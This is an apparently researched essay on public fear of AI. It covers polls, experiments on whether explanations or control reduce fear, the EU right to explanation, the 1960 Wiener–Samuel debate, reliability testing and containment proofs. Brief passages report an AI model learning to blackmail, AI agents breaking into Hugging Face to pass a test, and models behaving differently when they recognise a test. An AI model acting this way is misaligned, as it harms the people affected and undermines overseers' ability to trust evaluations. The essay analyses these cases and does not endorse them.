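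The gap in the polls reflects what researchers have studied. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. On average, each publication used the word "trust" more than 100 times, but hardly any empirical study dealt with artificial general intelligence. Biały and colleagues also criticize researchers for using "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" as if they were interchangeable. Yet a person can trust a hospital's AI because she trusts the hospital, without having any opinion about the software.

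#### Who should make the decision

Pollsters get their clearest answers when they ask whether people or AI should make decisions. Rutgers researchers asked Americans about five decisions: whom to hire, who gets a loan, which students a college admits, which prisoners get parole, and which patients have a medical procedure first. For each of these, fewer than one in ten people would give AI the last word with nobody supervising it, and roughly half (45 to 54 percent) would keep AI out of the decision entirely. In a 2018 Edelman survey, 88 percent of the public said humans will always need to play an active part in overseeing AI.

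A Quinnipiac poll asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Three percent wanted to rely on the AI alone, while 81 percent wanted both. This suggests that people value human involvement for its own sake, and not simply because they think AI makes too many mistakes. But a patient could reasonably hope that a doctor and an AI together would catch more than either would alone, and some people may not have believed the premise.

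These are preferences about control, and they are stronger and more consistent than the fears the polls show. People can oppose letting a program decide on parole without believing the program is dangerous. They may prefer a judge who explains her decision simply because she can be questioned about it and overruled.

#### A pace that surprises people

Slightly more than half of Americans say that AI is developing faster than they expected. In 2018, about half of Edelman's respondents said that technological change in general was too fast. These figures are similar, but they measure different things. "Too fast" is a complaint, while "faster than expected" can also describe a pleasant surprise. Answering the AI question also requires people to remember an expectation that many of them may never have formed.

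The public already expected rapid progress in 2018, when the median respondent in Zhang and Dafoe's survey gave a 54 percent chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human by 2028. If people took that forecast seriously, it is surprising that so many found AI's progress in the following years fast. More likely, both answers reflect a general sense that AI is moving quickly, so they are weak evidence of whether its speed makes it harder to understand.

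### Control beside jobs, privacy and misinformation

Loss of control is one of several worries people have. Surveys that asked the same people about several dangers are better evidence of how these worries compare than percentages from different polls, because results depend so much on how questions are worded.

Zhang and Dafoe asked about 13 problems that AI might cause. Respondents thought threats to data privacy, cyber attacks, surveillance and digital manipulation were the most likely to affect many people within ten years. Two of the other nine problems are about losing control. In one, which experts call a failure of value alignment, an AI system unintentionally acts against its users' values, for example by physically harming people. Respondents rated this in the middle, about as likely as unemployment. They rated the other, a failure of critical systems that kills at least a tenth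 of humanity, among the least likely.

Respondents also rated this second failure as slightly less important to manage than the first, although it would kill far more people. Zhang and Dafoe infer that people gave less weight to dangers they thought improbable. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it means a low rating for a catastrophe does not show that people would take it lightly if they thought it might happen. Zhang and Dafoe also note that the news had widely covered the four top problems around the time of the survey.

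| Survey | Losing control | Jobs | Privacy | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | Middle and lowest groups | Middle group | Highest group | Highest group |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025, reported by Futurism | 67% ("beyond our control") | 71% | No figure reported | 77% (political chaos) |
| YouGov, April 2026, open conversations | 20% raised it | 29% raised it | 21% raised it | Second most common theme |
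| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Not asked | 58% expect a negative effect | 69% expect a negative effect | 51% expect a negative effect |

The Reuters/Ipsos poll and the YouGov study show how much higher the figures can be when pollsters name the worry themselves. When a pollster reads out "consequences beyond our control", two-thirds of people say that it worries them or that they believe it, though some may not have thought of it before. YouGov instead had an AI program ask 1,184 Americans what they would want to say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. One in five raised the possibility of advanced AI escaping control, causing a catastrophe or changing who holds power.

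That is less than a third of the prompted figure, though the two results do not measure quite the same thing. YouGov's theme also covers the fear that people might turn AI into a weapon, so the share who spoke of machines escaping control must be 20 percent or lower. The interviewer asked up to 12 questions and adapted them to each person's answers, which gave people more chances to mention a danger than a single open question would. The participants had also volunteered to talk to an AI, which people who are very frightened of AI might well have declined to do, and YouGov does not regard the sample as representative.

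YouGov counted 1,383 mentions of the subject, nearly six for each person who raised it, and rated the tone of these passages as more negative than that of any other theme. Fear of losing control may therefore be strong in a minority, while a majority will agree with it when a pollster suggests it. A poll that reports only the share who agree could not distinguish this pattern from mild unease among everyone.

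How fear of losing control compares with fear about jobs also depends on the method. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the two were only 4 points apart. In YouGov's conversations, about a third fewer people raised catastrophe and loss of control than raised work. Misinformation ranks above loss of control in all three surveys that included control, though it's harder to say by how much. Annenberg's 2026 surveys covered 13 possible effects of AI, from the creative arts to household bills, but not loss of control.

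### Differences between countries

In the most recent comparison, which measures acceptance, Edelman (2025) asked people in five countries how they felt about the growing use of AI. Answers at one end of a five-point scale counted as embracing it, and answers at the other end as rejecting it. In China, 54 percent embraced it and 10 percent rejected it. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, 16 to 18 percent embraced it and 42 to 49 percent rejected it. Brazil was in between, with 35 percent embracing it and 24 percent rejecting it.

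Older studies also found large differences between countries. Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* and found that the countries differed in how common each of those four reactions was. In *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2021) reviewed surveys and concluded that trust in AI is higher in East Asia.

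These differences suggest that opacity alone doesn't explain fear of AI. Neural networks are as hard to understand in China as in the United States, so if opacity frightened people by itself, opinion in the two countries should be much closer. Opacity could still explain the fear if people in one country heard more about it or minded it more than people in the other. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same questions about understanding and control in both countries, and none of these three sources reports such a comparison.

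Other explanations are possible, such as trust in government, economic growth or the tone of the news, but these surveys did not test them. Edelman does report that people in developed countries are less eager to buy new products quickly and tend to wait until a technology is well established. Some of the Americans and Germans who reject the growing use of AI may therefore be responding as they would to any new technology, without necessarily fearing AI.

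The answer options a survey offers can also distort comparisons between countries. When Zhang and Dafoe compared their result on careful management with a European survey from 2017, the United States ranked among the lowest: 82 percent of Americans agreed, against an average of 88 percent in the European Union. But more Americans had answered "don't know", and they were no more likely than Europeans to disagree (6 percent against 7 percent).

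## Whether explanations, knowledge or a say in the outcome reduce fear

If people fear AI because they don't understand it, understanding it better should make them less afraid. WIPO's contributors recommended explanations and education without testing either. Researchers have since tested both, along with a third remedy, letting people change the machine's decisions.

Even if a remedy reduced fear, that would not prove what caused the fear, just as a cup of tea may calm a flyer whose nerves had nothing to do with a lack of tea. A failed remedy would be more informative, provided it had improved people's understanding and the researchers had measured fear. Most researchers measured trust or willingness to use a product instead.

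### A short explanation of a skin test

The best evidence that explanations help comes from medicine, where people are often reluctant to use AI even when it outperforms doctors. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,699 people. Participants believed they understood a doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's, and this made them less willing to use the algorithm. A brief explanation of how the algorithm worked made them more willing to use it.

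The explanations were very simple. One diagram showed the algorithm comparing a photograph of a mole with a library of harmless and cancerous moles, then rating the risk as low or high. In one of two such experiments, the explanation made people as willing to use the algorithm as to use a doctor. In the other, it closed most of the gap between people's sense of how well they understood the algorithm and the doctor, but the gap in willingness fell only from 1.08 to 0.58 points on a seven-point scale. About half of the reluctance in that experiment apparently had another cause.

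The researchers also bought Google advertisements for a skin cancer app. One version said only that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other added that the algorithm compares their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. People clicked on the second version about twice as often (6.4 percent against 3.3 percent). The longer text may have made people feel they understood the app, or it may just have made the app sound more competent.

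### Judges and doctors are opaque too

Patients accept human doctors even when they can't follow their reasoning. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) suggests that this is partly because people overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. In three experiments with about 400 participants each, some participants immediately rated their understanding of a decision process on a scale from 1 to 7. Others first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to show people how little they know.

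| Decision | Human, rated at once | Human, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated at once | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant reoffend? | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| How good is a job applicant? | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Does a scan show disease? | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People overrated their understanding of both algorithms and humans, but far more so for humans. Before explaining, they rated their understanding of the judge 1.39 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. Among those who had tried to explain, the difference was 0.19 points.

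In a further experiment, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and others that it is very difficult. Those told it was easy overrated their understanding of the judge by 1.38 points, and the others by 0.48. The message had no clear effect on how they rated the algorithm. It seems that people imagine how they would decide and assume that a judge does much the same, but are less inclined to assume this of a machine.

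Opacity therefore puts people off only when they notice it. But pointing out that human minds are opaque too may not reduce fear of AI. In these experiments the two ratings converged mainly because people became less sure that they understood the human, and someone who realises that she doesn't understand her doctor has no obvious reason to feel calmer about a computer.

### What explanations do to trust

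Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. A correlation of that size means explainability accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in trust. Results varied widely between studies, and most of the systems were not generative AI.

Individual studies can report much larger effects. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people judged loan applications with the help of AI. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 when the system gave no explanation and 4.22 when people could explore its explanations interactively. The difference is about 1.8 standard deviations, more than four times what a correlation of 0.2 would suggest, so the study needs repeating with more people.

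The trust questionnaire in the loan study also included questions about how predictable and reliable the system seemed. People who feel they understand a system will naturally call it predictable, so part of the increase in "trust" may just be an increase in the feeling of understanding. None of the questions was about fear.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

An explanation can reassure people without being accurate. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people with no medical training to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without the verdict of an AI system, which classified ten of them correctly. Some people saw only the verdict and the system's confidence level. Others also read reasons written by a language model. It wrote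 them to fit a verdict that another model had already reached, so they were not a record of how the system had reached it.

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Verdict with written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written reasons mainly made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They raised accuracy by 13.4 points on the ten verdicts the AI got right and lowered it by 21.1 points on the two it got wrong, for a net gain of about 7.7 points across all twelve. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had reacted to right and wrong verdicts in the same way, verdicts with reasons would have lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and verdicts without reasons by 3.0.

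Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and that reasons from a language model made them more confident in their wrong answers. In one case, the AI called a harmless but odd-looking mole melanoma, and the language model supplied a textbook sign of melanoma, that one half did not match the other. The sign was plausible enough to mislead someone who had never examined a mole. Doctors, who had a harder task, resisted the AI's mistakes and did best when they saw only its verdict.

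A company could probably use explanations like these to make people less afraid of its systems. People would feel that they understood the systems, but would be no better at predicting when they would fail. Accurate explanations could make people more afraid, because an honest explanation of a leading AI model would have to include the fact that its developers can explain only some of what it does. An experiment on fear would therefore have to test separately whether an explanation helped people predict the system, since it might reassure them without doing so.

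### People who know less can be more receptive

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were typically more open to it. Their paper, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, draws on data from several countries and six further studies. The finding counts against Gurry's hope that facts would clear up the public's misgivings, at least for people's willingness to use AI.

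Tully and colleagues think this happens because AI seems more magical to people who know little about it, who feel awe when it does something that seems to require human qualities. The pattern changed for tasks that people did not think required such qualities. The researchers warn that demystifying AI may make it less appealing. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary for marketers, adds that selling AI as magic may lead people to overestimate what it can do.

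Not understanding a machine can produce wonder as well as alarm, and in these studies the wonder made people want to use it. They may still have been afraid. The researchers report that differences in how much people feared AI's impact on humanity did not explain the pattern. They wrote in The Conversation that people with lower literacy also tended to find AI less capable, less ethical and a bit scary. If so, the same people can be both more frightened of AI and keener to use it, and an experiment that measures only willingness to use AI could lead researchers to conclude that fear fell when it rose, or the reverse.

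### Experts and everyone else

Experts are much less worried about AI than the public. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, compares 5,410 American adults with people who work on or study AI. According to eWeek, 15 percent of the 1,013 experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51 percent of the public. The share who were more excited than concerned was 47 percent among experts and 11 percent among the public.

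Experts may be less worried about AI partly because unworried people are more likely to choose careers in it. If 500 of 1,000 students are worried about AI, and 2 percent of the worried students and 10 percent of the others go to work in the field, it gains 10 worried people and 50 unworried ones. About 17 percent of these new experts are worried, which is close to Pew's figure, even though learning about AI changed no one's mind. Experts may also have better pay and more secure jobs because of AI, which would make them more positive about it however much they understood.

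Both groups wanted more personal control over how AI is used in their lives, and both doubted that regulation would go far enough. If people wanted control because they didn't understand the technology, experts should want it much less.

### Worry among people who use AI

Most people get to know AI by using it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center grouped Americans by how often they had used AI in the past month. Heavy users were those who had used it many times or almost every day.

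| Answer | When asked (2026) | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the country | June–July | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for the country | February–March | 46% | 47% | 34% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | June–July | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will be bad for privacy | June–July | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| AI will be good for education | June–July | 14% | 23% | 44% |
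| AI will be good for medical research | February–March | 31% | 52% | 72% |

Heavy users of AI have a better opinion of it overall than non-users do, and they seem to expect more benefits from it. But they are just as likely to expect it to harm jobs and privacy.

People also worried about their own jobs at similar rates, however much they used AI. In the winter survey, 26 percent of non-users and 31 percent of heavy users worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours to AI. But many more of the non-users did not work. Among people who had jobs, the shares were roughly 46 percent of non-users, 39 percent of light users and 42 percent of heavy users, and the groups are too small for these differences to mean much.

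In a Rutgers survey in the summer of 2026, 48 percent of daily AI users said they were worried about AI in general, compared with half of all adults. Daily users were more likely to say they understood the basics of how AI works (82 percent, compared with 59 percent of all adults), but they knew little more when tested. They got 49 percent right on average when judging whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and all adults got 48 percent. Both scores were close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

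These surveys can't show how knowledge affects worry, because the frequent users didn't know more. They do show that people can feel well informed and still worry. A pollster's commentary, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), reports that optimism is highest among the people who use AI most. This fits the Annenberg results, though these users may also worry.

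Self-selection affects all these comparisons. People who like AI use it more, and people who come to dislike it may stop. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share of non-users rose from 16 to 21 percent, and non-users became gloomier about AI's effect on the country. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so non-users may have become gloomier partly because disappointed users joined the group.

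Changes over time are less affected by this problem. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 percent between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, while confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46 percent. That confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. Republicans are unlikely to have learned how neural networks operate while Democrats forgot, so politics seems to have changed opinion far more than familiarity did.

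Better evidence could come from people who did not choose to use AI. In a Rutgers survey, nearly a third of employed adults said their job requires them to use it. If a company introduced the same tool in some randomly chosen offices before others, researchers could compare how worried staff were in offices with the tool and in those still waiting for it.

### A chance to adjust the answer

The third remedy gives people some control without changing how much they understand. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast how well students had done on a standardised test, and paid them according to their accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model built by experts. They knew the model made mistakes, and many people reject an algorithm for that reason even when it outperforms them.

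Participants were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. Lowering the limit on adjustments from ten percentile points to two made little difference, so people seemed to want some control, but not necessarily much. Those who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did.

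Nobody in these experiments learned how the model worked, so people can come to accept a machine without understanding it any better. Understanding a machine may also not be enough to make people accept it. The pollster at the Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of some Formula 1 drivers, who have complained that AI now helps decide how their engines deliver power at critical moments. They presumably know their cars extremely well, but still want to make that decision themselves.

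The result may not apply well to AI agents. A forecaster sees one number and can change it before it has any effect, whereas the user of a travel-booking agent may not see a booking until it is too late to change. Users could keep a real say by approving every payment, since payments are hard to undo. But the forecasting experiments suggest that people may be content with control that changes almost nothing, so a button that makes users feel in charge could calm them without preventing any harm. The overworked code reviewers described earlier still had a say, but they commented on a smaller share of the changes.

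Control can improve people's decisions as well as their mood if they use it to think for themselves. In the dermatology experiments, when the AI was wrong, both lay people and doctors did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. People who form a view first can compare it with the AI's answer.

Giving users a say in what an agent does also doesn't help anyone else the agent affects. Hugging Face's staff had no control over OpenAI's agents, and a better approval screen at OpenAI would not have helped them. People who fear machines that can disregard orders may feel safer knowing that someone can reliably stop the machines, even if that person is someone else. No published experiment appears to have tested whether having a stop button or the power to approve an agent's steps makes people less afraid of the agent.

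### A right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, already gives some people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that affect them. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes many systems for hiring, credit and access to public services. Article 86 excludes listed systems that help run critical infrastructure. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

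Suppose a bank turns down a woman's loan application because an AI system gave her a low credit score. She has the right to ask the bank what part the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. The bank might reply that her score was low mainly because of two missed payments, and that an employee followed the system's recommendation. The right does not entitle her to the model's weights or to a different decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already give her the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

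In Burrell's terms, the explanation that Article 86 requires is mainly a remedy for secrecy. Bonezzi and colleagues describe a case that shows its limits. Eric Loomis, an American who pleaded guilty in 2013 to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, received a six-year sentence based partly on an algorithm's estimate that he was likely to reoffend. He appealed because the company that owned the algorithm kept its workings secret. With an explanation of this kind, he might have learned which facts counted against him, but not necessarily how the algorithm had combined them.

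The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law known as the Omnibus entered into force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 86 is in a separate chapter of the Act, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But it depends on the rules for high-risk systems, including the record-keeping that would help an organisation give an explanation, so people probably can't count on it before December 2027.

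Even then, the right might affect how people feel without their using it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people who believed they could get an explanation of an algorithm felt they understood it better, even if they never read one. The belief made them feel empowered and could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. Article 86 could therefore make Europeans more comfortable with automated decisions without helping them understand the systems any better, even if hardly anyone asks for an explanation.

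## Whether failing to understand a machine is a good reason to fear it

An explanation that calms people without helping them predict a system benefits them only if they had nothing to fear. A fear can have a silly cause and still be correct, so knowing what frightens people does not settle whether they should be frightened. Two men who knew the computers of their day well argued about this question in *Science* in 1960.

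### Wiener's argument about time

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people might eventually be able to understand every part of a machine's behaviour, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A fast machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and by then criticism is no use.

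Wiener reasoned that people control things by acting, seeing what happens and correcting themselves. When a machine works too fast for them, they may still be able to act but no longer see in time what needs correcting. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles can't stand up because he can't feel the position of his body. Similarly, an off switch doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Wiener concluded that if people can't correct a machine while it is running, they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

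In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. In another, a machine that learned from war games wins a real war on points but destroys the country it was defending. The delay ruins the factory owner even though he probably understands his program quite well, since all it does is make as many bottles as possible. Opacity makes such delays longer, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on it.

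Wiener returned to the problem in his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.* In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he asks what happens when people must put the right questions to a machine in advance, without fully understanding how it will answer them.

Contrary to Gurry, Wiener thought that ignorance had made the public too calm about machines. The people he met believed that a machine must always remain subject to its maker, because it could produce only what someone had put into it. He attributed this belief to an imperfect understanding of modern machines, and thought it led people to dismiss real dangers.

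### Samuel's reply

Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written such a program, replied in *Science* in September 1960, defending a belief Wiener wanted people to abandon.

In extracts from his reply to Wiener, collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel argues that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that except when it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. *The Original AI Doomer*, Pessimists Archive's commentary on the dispute, includes the words "Wiener to the contrary", which are missing from that extract.

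A year earlier, Samuel had described exactly what he put into his program in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. The program looked several moves ahead and scored each resulting position by adding up features of the board, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied the rules, a list of features he thought might matter, and the information that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He left the program to work out the weights, and whether each of the other features was good or bad, by playing. After 8 or 10 hours, it could play better than he did.

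Samuel remarked that if he had reversed the sign on the score for having more pieces, the program would have learned to play "give-away" checkers and kept getting better at it. The example supports both men. The goal came from the programmer, as Samuel insisted, but a machine that learns will pursue a wrong goal as skilfully as a right one, as Wiener feared.

Samuel and Wiener were also partly answering different questions. Samuel was explaining where a machine's behaviour comes from, while Wiener was asking when people find out about it. Even if every one of the machine's winning moves followed from Samuel's instructions, he could still lose the game because he had not foreseen where those instructions led.

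### What learning from data does to the reply

Samuel's paper mentions another way to make machines learn, by rewarding and punishing a randomly connected network. He set it aside because practical devices of that kind seemed a long way off. Today's models are much closer to that network than to his checkers program. Samuel chose every feature his program could use, but nobody chooses the features of a large language model, so researchers have to look for them afterwards.

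Samuel's reply is still true about causes, since people supply the training data, the training procedure and the random starting numbers that produce a model's weights. It was reassuring in 1960 because he knew what he had put in, but no one has read all the text that goes into a language model. If Anthropic is right that Claude learned to blackmail partly from stories about evil machines, then people put that behaviour in without meaning to.

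Subsidiary intentions have changed in the same way. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test people had set them, so the break-in was a subsidiary intention of the kind Samuel described. But no programmer had specified the rules that led to it. Samuel's argument still works against the idea that a machine must have a will of its own, or resent its makers, before it can do something they did not want, but Wiener's argument does not depend on that idea.

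Samuel's position also reached the general public as reassurance. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, told readers of Fortune that a computer's conclusions follow logically from the data and program fed into it. But the public also saw films about machines that escape control. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, describes a decade of them, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Colossus*, in which an intelligent computer takes over the world.

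Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on Wiener's work drafted for a fellow professor, he called Wiener's later concern "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified, since computers had done a great deal of good (Samuel, 1981). Two decades without a catastrophe are fair evidence about the computers of that period but weaker evidence about different machines. Samuel also wrote that Wiener would have been far more worried if he had foreseen how powerful computers were becoming.

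### Programs that nobody understands any longer

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, found a weakness in Samuel's position unrelated to learning. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) wrote that Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, was based on explicit theories. If a user thought one of its results was wrong, and the program had no bug, she was disputing mathematics that she could look up. Many government and military programs, by contrast, were based on no theory. He called them "enormous patchworks" of techniques strung together until they worked, and his examples included programs that selected targets in Vietnam.

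Weizenbaum (1976) takes this further in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He first describes the programmer as a lawgiver whose commands the machine carries out more dutifully than any emperor's troops, which is also Samuel's picture of the machine. But he also describes programs whose structure only their author understands, if anyone does. After the author leaves, a large program of this sort can keep running for years when nobody can explain it.

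People had written these programs line by line, so training is not the only way to produce a machine that nobody understands. But however tangled the programs became, each line had once had a purpose that somebody in Weizenbaum's time could perhaps reconstruct, whereas a weight in a neural network never had one.

Weizenbaum worried more that nobody would answer for machines than that they would escape. If no theory lies behind a program's output, people have no basis for challenging it, and nobody is responsible for it. His student Ronni Rosenberg developed the point in a master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), which observes that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who needs to understand it and for what purpose. An airline's reservation system can be perfectly clear to the clerk who uses it every day and baffling to the analyst who has to modify it. When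 users can't check what a system does, they must either do its work themselves or accept whatever it produces. In Rosenberg's view, their reliance then turns into unjustified trust, and they may lose control of the processes they bought the computer to monitor.

Failing to understand a machine is a good reason to object to its use, even when it works well. A prisoner whose parole depends on an unexplained score has a legitimate complaint even if the score is accurate. But failing to understand a machine is a weaker reason to fear it, because a program that no one can challenge may still be right nearly all the time.

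### Reliability in place of explanation

Medicine has many counterexamples to Rosenberg's assumption that trust without understanding is unjustified. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, collected some in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have given lithium for decades to stabilise patients' moods, although how it works is still uncertain. They had good reason to, because patients who took these drugs did better. London argues that people should judge medical AI the same way, by carefully testing how accurate it is for a particular purpose, and that insisting on an explanation could harm patients if it means accepting less accuracy.

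Explanations in medicine have also misled people badly. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often came before sudden death, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The reasoning was sensible, but no large trial had tested it. In the trial that Echt and colleagues reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. An unexplained machine with a long record of good results may well deserve more trust than that treatment did.

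The necessary length of the record can be calculated. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.001, so 3,000 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. In general, when there are no failures, the upper limit at that confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

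| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this allows in a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 a day |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 every ten days |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. A drug trial with 3,000 patients leaves the same limit for a side effect that never appeared. Regulators can accept this limit because a drug harms one patient at a time, doctors report what they see, and the manufacturer can withdraw the product. A thousand wrong train tickets a day would be tolerable for similar reasons, but a thousand break-ins a day would not.

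Testing alone can't show that disasters are rare enough. Aviation authorities want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, so they rely largely on knowledge of how the parts work and fail. An AI company can shorten the testing time by running thousands of copies of a model at once, but it still has to invent realistic tests for all of them. Measured reliability can therefore replace explanation when failures are small and frequent enough to count, but engineers also need some understanding of the system when a single failure would be intolerable.

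The limits in the table also hold only if ordinary use resembles the trials. Suppose that 1 percent of real tasks are unlike anything in the 3,000 trials. The trials provide no evidence about those tasks, so the system might fail at all of them. The limit on the overall failure rate then rises from 0.1 to about 1.1 percent, or up to 11,000 failures a day. A model that can recognise a test can create the same kind of mismatch by behaving differently when tested.

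Another advantage of lithium over a language model is that it never changes. When a company replaces its model after a few weeks, trials of the old model count for the new one only to the extent that the two are alike. Copies of a model also share the same weights, so an unusual request that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too, and they could all fail on the same day.

### A theorem about all programs

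Some people hold that testing and interpretability are both beside the point, because mathematics shows that nobody can ever guarantee a machine's behaviour. The best-known version is *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues. It uses computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot do. The proof is short:

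1. Suppose somebody has a checker that can examine any program whatever and always say correctly whether running it will harm people.
2. Take any program, and call it T. Write a new program that first runs T in a sealed simulation, where it can do no damage, and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T finishes, and does nothing if T runs for ever. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes.
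4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can work out, for every program, whether it will finish. So the checker cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that no single procedure can correctly judge every possible program. A program that prints "hello" and stops is clearly harmless. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that labels each program "harmless", "harmful" or "don't know". A careful company could use one and run only the programs labelled harmless, though it might have to reject many useful ones.

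Alfonseca and colleagues try to apply a claim about all programs to a single machine. They argue that a superintelligence could run any program, so its guards would have to be able to judge every program. But an ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and its owner needs to judge only the programs she is about to run.

The proof also depends on programs that may never finish. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces, and an agent stops when its budget runs out, so in principle someone could test every possible input. But a prompt of 1,000 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and the consequences also depend on the world outside the computer. That is an enormous practical obstacle, but it comes from size, not from Turing's theorem. The theorem is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a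 universal safety check, but it applies just as much to payroll software, so it gives no reason to fear AI more.

### Normal technology and loss of control

The argument between Wiener and Samuel is now largely about how much time people will have. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the calmer side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools and slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, meaning what people allow it to do, and they think people can limit its power without understanding its inner workings. Engineers already know many ways to do this, such as giving a system only the access it needs, monitoring it, building in circuit breakers that stop it automatically, and having outsiders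 audit it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies have a commercial reason to use these methods, since a product that nobody can control is hard to sell. They consider a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, the most speculative risk they discuss.

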